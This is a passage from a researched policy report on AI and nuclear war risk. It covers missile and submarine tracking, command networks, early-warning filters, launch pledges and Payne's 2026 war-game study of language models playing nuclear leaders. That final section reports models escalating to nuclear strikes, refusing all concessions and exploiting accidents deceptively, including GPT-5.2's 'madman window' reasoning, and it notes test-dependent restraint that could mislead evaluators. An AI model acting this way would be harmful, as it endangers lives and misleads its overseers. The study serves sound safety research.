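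A truck carrying a nuclear missile can keep moving while the weapon aimed at it is in flight. If it drives at 30 kilometres an hour and the warhead takes ten minutes to arrive, the truck could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 79 square kilometres. Doubling its speed quadruples the area. Better recognition software would not shrink the area, though the area would be smaller if the truck kept to roads.

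*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) uses a model developed at RAND to estimate how many weapons an attacker would need to destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher. Even with a ten-minute flight and warheads that destroy launchers kilometres away, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to cover a single truck. One or two accurate cruise missiles could be enough if fired from close by, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work. Better guidance in the last seconds of flight would also help the attacker. Guidance is the limit most likely to have weakened since 2018, because it depends heavily on software.

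An attacker would therefore have to bring its weapons near the launchers, where the defender could probably see them. Geist and Lohn calculated that opportunities to strike would last only minutes, which would press the attacker to act quickly and might convince the defender that it had to use its missiles or lose them. An arms control agreement could require rivals to keep certain weapons a set distance from the launchers, and inspectors could check this more easily than they could check what an algorithm does.

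The defender can also hide its launchers cheaply by moving them at night or under cloud, parking them in tunnels, stretching netting over roads and building decoys. If it takes three warheads to destroy each launcher, an attacker needs 300 to destroy 100 launchers. If the defender adds 300 decoys that the attacker can't tell apart from the real launchers, the attacker needs 1,200, most of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed each side. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that inexpensive or already available countermeasures made tracking by radar satellites unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously.

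Truck-mounted missiles are still not safe from a very large attack. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles persistently, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by bombing a wider area. AI would matter most to a state that has good sensors but too few warheads to bomb such an area.

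### Submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than truck-mounted missiles because seawater blocks nearly all radar and light. Searchers rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

Advocates of a "transparent ocean" hope to combine many weak signals, including sonar, the slight disturbance that a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the faint surface wakes that satellite radar can sometimes detect. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* predicts that AI will coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and stalk submarines. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese network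 with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. Asia Times reported a forecast by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, along with Chinese articles claiming that such a system could cut the survival of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on what each vessel sounds like.

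Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gives the most detailed case for doubt, starting with the mathematics of search. A ship that sweeps an area in parallel lines will eventually find a stationary object. A submarine can wander into water that the ship has already covered, so the chance of finding it never reaches 100 per cent. In the simplest model, where *T* is the time a full sweep takes, the chance of having found it by time *t* is

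*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*).

The search takes three times as long as a full sweep to reach 95 per cent and more than four times as long to reach 99. An attacker planning to disarm a rival has to find every submarine. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of locating each, its chance of locating all ten is only about 60 per cent. It must also track those it has found until it attacks. Winter-Levy noted that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could fail if it missed even one submarine.

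Sensors also report submarines that are not there. Searching a large area may involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a target or noise. Software that made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 100,000 would raise ten false alarms an hour. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but miss more submarines. Stefanick cites research showing that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. This limit matters for AI because even a better algorithm can extract only the information that the sensors have collected. Finabel (2026) adds that passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from other kinds.

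Following a submarine from close behind would avoid much of the searching. The US Navy did this during the Cold War, and Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of its Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that the Navy had known exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Those submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain such an advantage over Russia or China. The US had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Uncrewed vehicles could add to the fleet, but they usually lack the endurance to follow a submarine for long, and they risk being detected when they send messages to each other.

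Russia and China also keep their missile submarines close to home, in waters where they can place sensors. An American submarine hunting there would be a target too. If, to use invented numbers, it had a 1 per cent chance each day of finding a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors had a 3 per cent chance each day of finding the American submarine, the defender would make the first detection about three times in four. Stefanick therefore expects new undersea technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

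Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reached a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics as well as AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez judged a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Ocean warming may also make submarines harder to detect. NATO scientists found that warmer surface water bends sound downwards and could sharply shorten sonar ranges in the North Atlantic and western Pacific (summarised in EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*).

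These arguments are strongest for large fleets. Britain's only nuclear weapons are on its submarines, and it may have only one submarine on patrol, so an attacker might have to find and destroy only one at sea. The Cold War also showed that a government can believe its submarines are well hidden when they are not. Forecasters have estimated how detectable submarines would affect the risk of nuclear war.

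### Attacking the command network

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to block the launch order instead. AI could help it locate mobile command posts or command aircraft, but Winter-Levy pointed out that some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Locating such a bunker would therefore not help the attacker much.

Cyberattack is a more plausible route, and the hardest to assess from outside. Software that is good at finding flaws in code might let a state enter a rival's NC3, disable its early warning or delay its orders. Even a delay could matter if it gave the attacker time to find and destroy launchers. The same tools help defenders find and repair flaws first, and nobody can yet say whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

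The attacker would face several problems that better software does not solve. Nuclear networks use separate systems with different frequencies and software, and some parts may not be digital. The attacker would probably need to keep its access for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of an attack. Testing the code on the real network would carry the same risk, so the attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete intelligence about a closely guarded system.

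Some states have also arranged to retaliate without a working command network. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union considered a system that would launch its missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviets apparently chose a version called Perimetr instead, which passes launch authority to officers in the field. Such arrangements keep *c* in the formula from falling to zero, but they leave the decision to people who may know very little about what has happened.

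### Missile defence

A missile defence system covering the whole United States would have to detect and track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, and hit them within half an hour. AI could predict their paths faster and help separate real warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter interceptors.

The attacker can counter most of these improvements at lower cost, for example with decoys, which are usually cheaper than interceptors. A state that expects its rival to watch its missile tests can also change how its decoys behave in them, so that the rival trains its software on misleading data. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile defense would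 not stop other delivery systems, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans on its own.

Missile defence worries rivals more when combined with a first strike. A system that can stop 20 warheads makes almost no difference against 1,500, but it would stop most of them if a first strike had left the victim only 25. A government can therefore build a modest defence in good faith and still frighten a rival that fears losing its launchers. Missile defence is also the slowest of the four routes and the easiest to see, because interceptors and radars take years to build. The rival can use those years to add warheads.

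### Using AI to hide

Software that finds launchers can make mistakes, and the defender can try to cause them. Geist and Lohn ran workshops in 2017 at which nuclear and AI specialists discussed conditions in 2040. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one program learns to produce fakes by trying to fool another that learns to spot them. This group thought nearly all learning software was open to this kind of deception, and that states would use such deception to protect their launchers.

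A defender could place objects that a recognition program mistakes for missile trucks, or alter real trucks so that the program overlooks them. It could also start years ahead, driving its launchers in misleading patterns while a rival collects training data. Geist developed this argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. Drawing on Geist's work, Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. Geist has also argued that parts of the tracking problem may be too computationally hard for even extremely advanced AI to solve, though Winter-Levy declined to make so strong a claim.

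A defender also cannot be sure that its decoys fool the rival's software, because it has no copy of the latest version to test them against. But the defender keeps a deterrent if a few launchers or one submarine escape, so the attacker has to see through nearly every trick on the same day. This asymmetry is the best reason to expect second-strike capability to survive gradual progress in AI, and it holds even if the attacker has better AI.

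### Whether belief is enough

Some of the technical specialists at the workshops found limits like these reassuring. The strategists did not, because an adversary might act on what it feared AI could do. Geist and Lohn agreed with the strategists. They wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be destabilising, and that one that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that already did. Geist said in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* that people who expect to lose if they hesitate could get "itchier trigger fingers."

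The attacker's beliefs and the defender's enter the inequality in different places. An attacker that trusts its tracking system estimates a lower *L₁*, whether or not the system works. Suppose its experts expect a strike to reduce *L₁* to 10. If the leader sees a one-in-five chance that decoys have fooled the experts, and that the strike would then leave *L₁* at 95, the expected loss is 27 and the threshold is 27 per cent rather than 10. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could not test that claim before acting on it, and would probably doubt it.

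For a defender that fears for its forces, *L₁* is still about 95, because the stronger side could retaliate in full. But *p* rises, since the defender now thinks its rival has less to lose by attacking. If *L₁* is 95, even a *p* of 80 per cent does not make an all-out first strike worthwhile. Fear alone is therefore a weaker reason for pre-emption than Geist and Lohn suggest, unless the defender hopes that a small nuclear strike would frighten the other side into stopping.

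A state that doubts its missiles would survive a first strike has a strong reason to change how it operates them. It can plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack, but then a false alarm could start a war. It can also give more officers the authority to launch, or drive its missile trucks faster and risk more accidents. Geist and Lohn saw signs of this fear in Russia. Around 2000, Moscow expected mobile missiles to keep its deterrent safe and planned to give up its large silo-based ones. Growing anxiety about American capabilities seems to have led it to build a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and to rely more on launching during an attack.

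The Russian example shows that a state can change its nuclear posture because it believes in a threat, without proof that the threat is real. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because Russian planners were also worried about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. It also concerns arms racing and alert levels, and there is no comparable case of a state coming close to striking first because it thought software had found its own missiles.

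### Speed and surprise

Most of the reassuring arguments assume that the defender has time to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could upset mutual assured destruction. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) raises the same possibility for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at practically any mental task. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the result depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. If it does, the defender is exposed for a time.

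Some windows of vulnerability would be easier to notice than others. A navy can't cover an ocean with sensors in secret, and a rival that sees the work has years to respond. But a state can secretly improve the software it uses to read the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. It could become much better at finding missile trucks within months, and its rival, unaware of the change, might keep using the same netting and decoys.

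A nuclear-armed state might learn how to find another state's missile trucks without having set out to. Suppose a company testing a new general-purpose model noticed that the model could pick them out in ordinary satellite images, and told only its own government. That government would know the trucks were exposed while their owner did not, and it would have good reason to keep this secret.

Armed forces change more slowly than laboratories. Winter-Levy expects that even after an overnight breakthrough, a state would need time to test it, rewrite its plans and rehearse an attack with thousands of steps. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm it. A threatened state might still not want to rely on such restraint. Some writers, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), think it could go to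 war to stop a rival from getting the AI.

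## AI in warning, advice and launch decisions

A leader with no hope of disarming a rival might still start a nuclear war because of a false warning or bad advice. In the first-strike calculation, such errors raise *p*, the probability the leader assigns to the rival being about to attack. AI could affect the decision by launching weapons without a human order, by advising the person who gives the order, or by filtering the sensor data and intelligence that person receives. Governments' promises have mostly been about launch, although armed forces are much more likely to use AI for advice and filtering.

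### Perimetr

As far as the public record shows, the Soviet Union came closer to automatic launch than any other state. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), its Perimetr system, also called Perimeter or Dead Hand, would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. The system used fixed rules, not machine learning, and a person still had to take the last step.

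In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long explains why Moscow wanted such a system. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can name their successors in advance or let commanders launch on their own authority, and the United States has done both at various times. The Soviet Union had no clear line of succession, and its civilian leaders did not trust the military. Long suggests that a ruler with the same worries might one day be tempted to use software that imitates the ruler's own nuclear decisions, though nobody knows how accurate the imitation would be.

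Two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs a dead hand too. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose the idea, but they say automation might also make nuclear threats more frightening. A nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, whereas an automated system would carry it out regardless. In their survey, British members of parliament were somewhat more willing to abandon Estonia when Russia's threat was automated.

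### Promises of human control

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decision | Whether the current administration still holds to it |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, advice and any means of checking |
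| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | How the president reaches those decisions |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | How either side would apply it |

The 2022 review goes furthest because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the orders the president gives. The current status of its pledge is unclear. According to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), the head of US Strategic Command repeated the pledge to the Senate in March 2025, but the Trump administration published no posture review that year and has neither renewed nor withdrawn the pledge. China's position has also become vaguer. A year after the joint statement, its white paper on arms control called for human control of "relevant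 weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, described the 2024 statement as a sentence that the US and Chinese governments both included in their accounts of a meeting. He would not call it an agreement, but it still counts as a success in arms control between the two countries.

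U.S. law is weaker than summaries of it suggest. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A launch would satisfy this policy if the president followed an AI's advice and an officer then turned a key. The section also supports the use of AI in early-warning networks. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by forbidding federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

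The latest pledge is broader and even less definite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called only for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

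### Would any leader delegate?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that these promises address a danger that hardly exists. It claims that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgment. An elected leader who proposed handing over the decision would soon be out of office. Autocrats are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

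The essay adds practical reasons. Nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy might manipulate its inputs. Armed forces also have little use for it, because nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen long in advance, whereas in a conventional war they must find and strike thousands of moving targets.

The origin of the American pledge supports the essay's argument. Chris McGuire, who proposed it inside the White House in 2021, recalled on ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. They seem to have accepted the sentence partly because they had more urgent things to argue about.

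Perimetr, however, complicates the claim about autocrats. A dictator who would never share power while alive may still want to guarantee retaliation after death, and one who distrusts the generals may prefer to rely on a machine. The essay argues convincingly that no leader will hand over the launch decision while still able to make it, but its case is much weaker for the minutes after an attack has killed the leader or cut every line to the bunker.

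Pledges not to automate launch decisions cannot settle doubts about what a state has done, because rivals have no reliable way to check them. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but a state will not show a rival its launch software for fear that the rival will find a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz think a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible to verify. They favour one anyway, because a government would face worse consequences for breaking a formal promise. A government might also falsely claim to have automated its forces in order to frighten its neighbours.

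An unverifiable pledge therefore works best among governments that already had no wish to automate. The 2024 statement also left out Russia, which inherited Perimetr. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that a nuclear order led by two powers is giving way to a more volatile one with three. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

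Even if states fully kept a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, most of the problem would remain. A president who personally gives the launch order after seeing only what software has selected has kept that promise. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that states broadly agree on human control over nuclear decisions but not on what it means.

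### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983, the Soviet watch officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed as a false alarm a warning that five intercontinental missiles were coming from the United States. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), written for the policy institute Chatham House, gives two reasons for his doubt. The Americans seemed unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and the warning system was new and little tested. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, and Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for not following procedure.

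An AI filter might well have stopped this alarm before it reached Petrov, because sunlight on a cloud does not climb and accelerate like a rocket. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of real ones, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor.

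The filter might also have made the night more dangerous. Such software learns from examples, and a new satellite system would have supplied few examples of sunlight at that angle. A program trained without any could have labelled the sunlight a launch with high confidence. Petrov's doubts came from outside the sensor data. He expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles, and he did not fully trust the new equipment. If the screen had shown a confirmed attack without a missile count, he would have lost the first reason, and a long record of correct calls by the software would have weakened the second.

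A filter can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack. If its designers had taught it Petrov's rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, it would have dismissed a real five-missile strike, perhaps one aimed at the leadership in Moscow, and an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it.

### How far to believe an alarm

Suppose that *a* is the chance of an attack in a given hour before any alarm sounds, *h* is the share of real attacks that the system detects, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm in an hour with no attack. The chance that an alarm is real is then

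P(attack | alarm) = *ah* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that the system detects 95 per cent of real attacks, and that an AI filter cuts false alarms from one in every 1,000 hours to one in every 10,000.

| | Chance that an alarm is real, without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Calm period, *a* = 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Severe crisis, *a* = 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 90% |

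The filter reduces false alarms from about nine a year to about one. In a calm period, an officer should still disbelieve the alarm, as Petrov did. In a crisis, when an unfiltered alarm is as likely to be false as true, an alarm that passes the filter is real nine times out of ten.

Whether this makes war less likely depends on how leaders respond to the remaining alarms. The yearly danger is the number of false alarms a year multiplied by the chance that leaders act on each. A tenfold cut in false alarms lowers the danger unless leaders become at least ten times as likely to act on those that remain. That could happen with a leader who would fire only if at least 60 per cent sure of an attack. Such a leader would ignore every crisis alarm from the old system but might act on a rare false alarm from the new one.

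The figure of 90 per cent also assumes that the filter works as well in a crisis as in testing. Messmer gives a good reason to doubt this. There is very little data from nuclear crises, and crises differ from peacetime in ways that training data may not capture. Rivals move their forces, jam each other's radars and fire missiles in unfamiliar patterns. If the filter stopped helping in those conditions, the true chance that an alarm was real would fall back to 49 per cent, but the filter's users would still believe it was 90 per cent.

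### The case for better warning

Messmer nevertheless thinks that AI in early warning could reduce the danger, and many specialists on both sides of the Pacific agree. Existing warning systems already make mistakes, and exhausted people have to interpret their warnings quickly. AI can recognise patterns faster than they can and compare more data. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and detection takes 2, assessment 8 and sending the order 5, the leader has 15 minutes to decide. Software that cut assessment to 3 minutes would give the leader 20, a third more time to telephone the rival or wait for radar data.

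McGuire, who suggested the American pledge, says it is "profoundly wrong" to read the pledge as a ban on AI throughout NC3, and he expects great benefits in warning and detection. Some of the Chinese scholars Saalman surveys are also hopeful. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear states distrust each other and have to guess at each other's intentions. But the report also warned that American reconnaissance would expose mobile missiles. Better reconnaissance may therefore reassure the government that has it while frightening the rival whose launchers it exposes.

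The hopeful case rests mostly on how such software is expected to perform, since armed forces publish no record of how it does perform. It is still stronger than the pessimistic case in calm periods, when the main worry is false alarms from sensors that malfunction or misread what they detect, and there is plenty of ordinary data to train the software on.

The risk of a false alarm depends greatly on where engineers put the AI software in a warning system. Suppose American satellites and radars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a false attack at a given moment, independently of each other, so the chance that both do so is one in a million. If a single program combined their data and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting that both had seen an attack, a confirmed false alarm would become about a hundred times more likely. Using separate software for each sensor, and still displaying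 the raw readings, would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of this danger.

### Deference to software

American presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long describes the small steps that could lead from it to an AI adviser. The same pages might first appear on a tablet, then include links to databases. The tablet might next suggest information the president seemed to want but had not asked for, and finally recommend courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks. Human advisers already do all of this. None of these steps looks like giving up control, and all are compatible with the 2024 statement. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a tool be tested and authorised again before it moves from a supporting task to a more sensitive one.

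A president woken at night to hear of incoming missiles may have no firm judgment yet, and little to base one on except what software has selected. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that recommendations whose reasoning nobody can inspect may bias a decision-maker towards acting. AI Frontiers is probably right, though, that a president who had already reached a firm judgment would not obey software that contradicted it.

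People lower in the chain of command, who have less authority and more alerts to process, are also more likely to defer to automated systems. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the final say and still fired on friendly aircraft. Messmer cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying targets, had a high error rate and that its operators lacked the time to check its recommendations. The American officials who called off the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 had time to examine the material behind the report, and did so.

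AI's role in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is harder to establish. Agahi reports more than 150 deaths, including those of at least 123 children, and cites the strike as an example of relying on AI without adequately checking the underlying intelligence. Newsweek reported in November that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not yet released its findings. Outlook India reports that Palantir, whose Maven targeting system US forces used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

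If old intelligence was the main cause of the mistaken strike, the same mistake could have happened without AI. If the software did contribute, the strike is evidence about conventional targeting, where Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day and nobody could examine each one for long. The strike is a poor guide to how a government's most senior people would behave after a warning of nuclear attack, because they would give that warning their full attention.

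### Fewer minutes to decide

The AI Frontiers essay dismisses the risk of automated launch and presents a greater concern, new weapons that leave people less time to decide, such as hypersonic gliders. These use AI-assisted guidance to steer around radars and defences. According to the essay, they could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to under 10 minutes.

That estimate seems too low for a country with infrared satellites, which would see the rocket that lifts the glider. Such a country would lose early confirmation by radar and a clear idea of where the weapon was heading. That loss is still serious because confirmation by a second kind of sensor is the best protection against a false alarm like Petrov's. How much AI contributes to the loss is unclear, though, since gliders with older guidance could also evade radar.

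AI could more directly shorten the time leaders have to decide by speeding up conventional war. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state under a similar assault might lose radars and command posts that also serve its nuclear forces before its leaders could tell whether the attacker meant to disarm it. The pledges about nuclear launch do not cover AI outside nuclear systems, which SIPRI notes can compress decisions in this way and so raise the risk of miscalculation.

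Delay has often been useful. AI Frontiers points out that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came up in the first days, and that the president's advisers later dropped them. A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable made a similar point about diplomacy, which is slow because it passes through people. The minutes AI saves in assessing an alarm help only if leaders use them to think, and a military that prizes speed may launch sooner instead. Leaders who trust their submarines to survive an attack can wait for the first explosion before deciding anything, which gives them far more time than any software could.

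### Forged images and voices

A forged video can change how people interpret a radar warning, although it cannot make the radar detect a missile. An essay in AI Frontiers says that forgeries have already misled heads of state, including some from nuclear-armed states, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. The essay does not connect any of these episodes with a nuclear alert. Before doing anything drastic, a leader would normally consult intelligence services, which have better sources than social media.

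A forgery is more dangerous when it coincides with another error. Suppose a government received a convincing recording of a rival's president ordering an attack in a calm week, and its officials briefly raised their estimate of an attack in the next hour from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the filtered warning system in the table gave a false alarm in that hour, officials would judge it 90 per cent likely to be real, compared with 9 per cent without the recording.

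Forgery also weakens one of the simplest remedies in a crisis, a telephone call between leaders, because a familiar voice is weaker evidence of who is speaking than it used to be. A government caught in a real provocation can also dismiss the genuine recording as fake. Codes and secure lines can establish who is speaking, provided that both sides set them up beforehand and still trust them. A third party that wanted to start a war would therefore have to deceive the warning system as well as fake a speech, or happen to release its forgery just before a false alarm.

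## How AI models and people behave in simulated nuclear crises

No leader is publicly known to have taken an AI system's advice in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have studied simulated crises. Some have had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. Others have asked people how they would respond to a nuclear threat that a machine would carry out. These experiments show that several models readily choose nuclear options under some conditions. They are much weaker evidence that AI makes first use of nuclear weapons more likely, because none measures what a leader does after hearing a model's advice.

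### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne loosely based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

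Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, which Payne adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protests through conventional war and nuclear threats to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each option but not the score, up to 1,000, that Payne used to rank it.

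| Level reached | How often |
|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | By at least one side in every game, and by both sides in 95% |
| "Limited nuclear use" or anything ranked above it | In 95% of games |
| A threat against the enemy's cities or anything ranked above it | In 76% of games |
| All-out nuclear war | Three times, once by choice |

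Press reports seemed to contradict each other because 95 per cent appears twice in these results. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling, while Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* uses it for nuclear strikes. Payne's results support both. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* is the clearest, reporting that at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

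Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported battlefield nuclear use in about 75 per cent of games. This is close to the average of the rates for Claude (86 per cent), Gemini (79 per cent) and GPT-5.2 (64 per cent). The figure for all games is higher because a game counted if either player used a weapon.

Even the count of 20 games may be slightly too high, because Payne included every option from limited nuclear use upwards. Two of those options threaten cities without attacking them, and on three occasions a model chose one of these when neither side had used a nuclear weapon.

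The share of games that included nuclear use can also make such use seem more common than it was. With two players and an average of about 16 turns, a game involved about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. Payne's tables imply that roughly 5 to 11 per cent of all decisions were at or above the level of limited nuclear use. Most moves were therefore below that level, although nearly every game reached it eventually.

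No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. Nuclear moves rarely made the other side retreat. Opponents de-escalated after a quarter of all nuclear moves, including threats. For moves at or above limited nuclear use, they did so after only four or five of the 28 that had a following turn.

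All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it. The other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several battlefield strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games because Payne gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of one. Payne set that rate as part of the design, so the two accidental wars don't show how often real accidents would happen. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident, and some models planned to exploit the other side's confusion. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its own accidents had opened a "'madman' window," because its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

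### What the deadline changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and nine had no deadline and could run to 40. Claude and Gemini behaved about as aggressively with a deadline as without one, but GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive with one. Without a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons in only one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six.

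Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rated its answers, and that this gave the model a high threshold for escalation without forbidding it. Payne could not confirm this because OpenAI does not publish the details. A tester who had seen only the longer games would have judged GPT-5.2 to be much safer than it was in the shorter ones.

The deadline may not have caused the change. Payne never ran the same story with and without one, and the stories with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, Payne told the models that an enemy nuclear attack was probably hours away and that "success requires decisive nuclear action." In another, the models were warned of the regime's destruction and told that all options must be considered despite the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate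 the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the story.

### Rules that rewarded escalation

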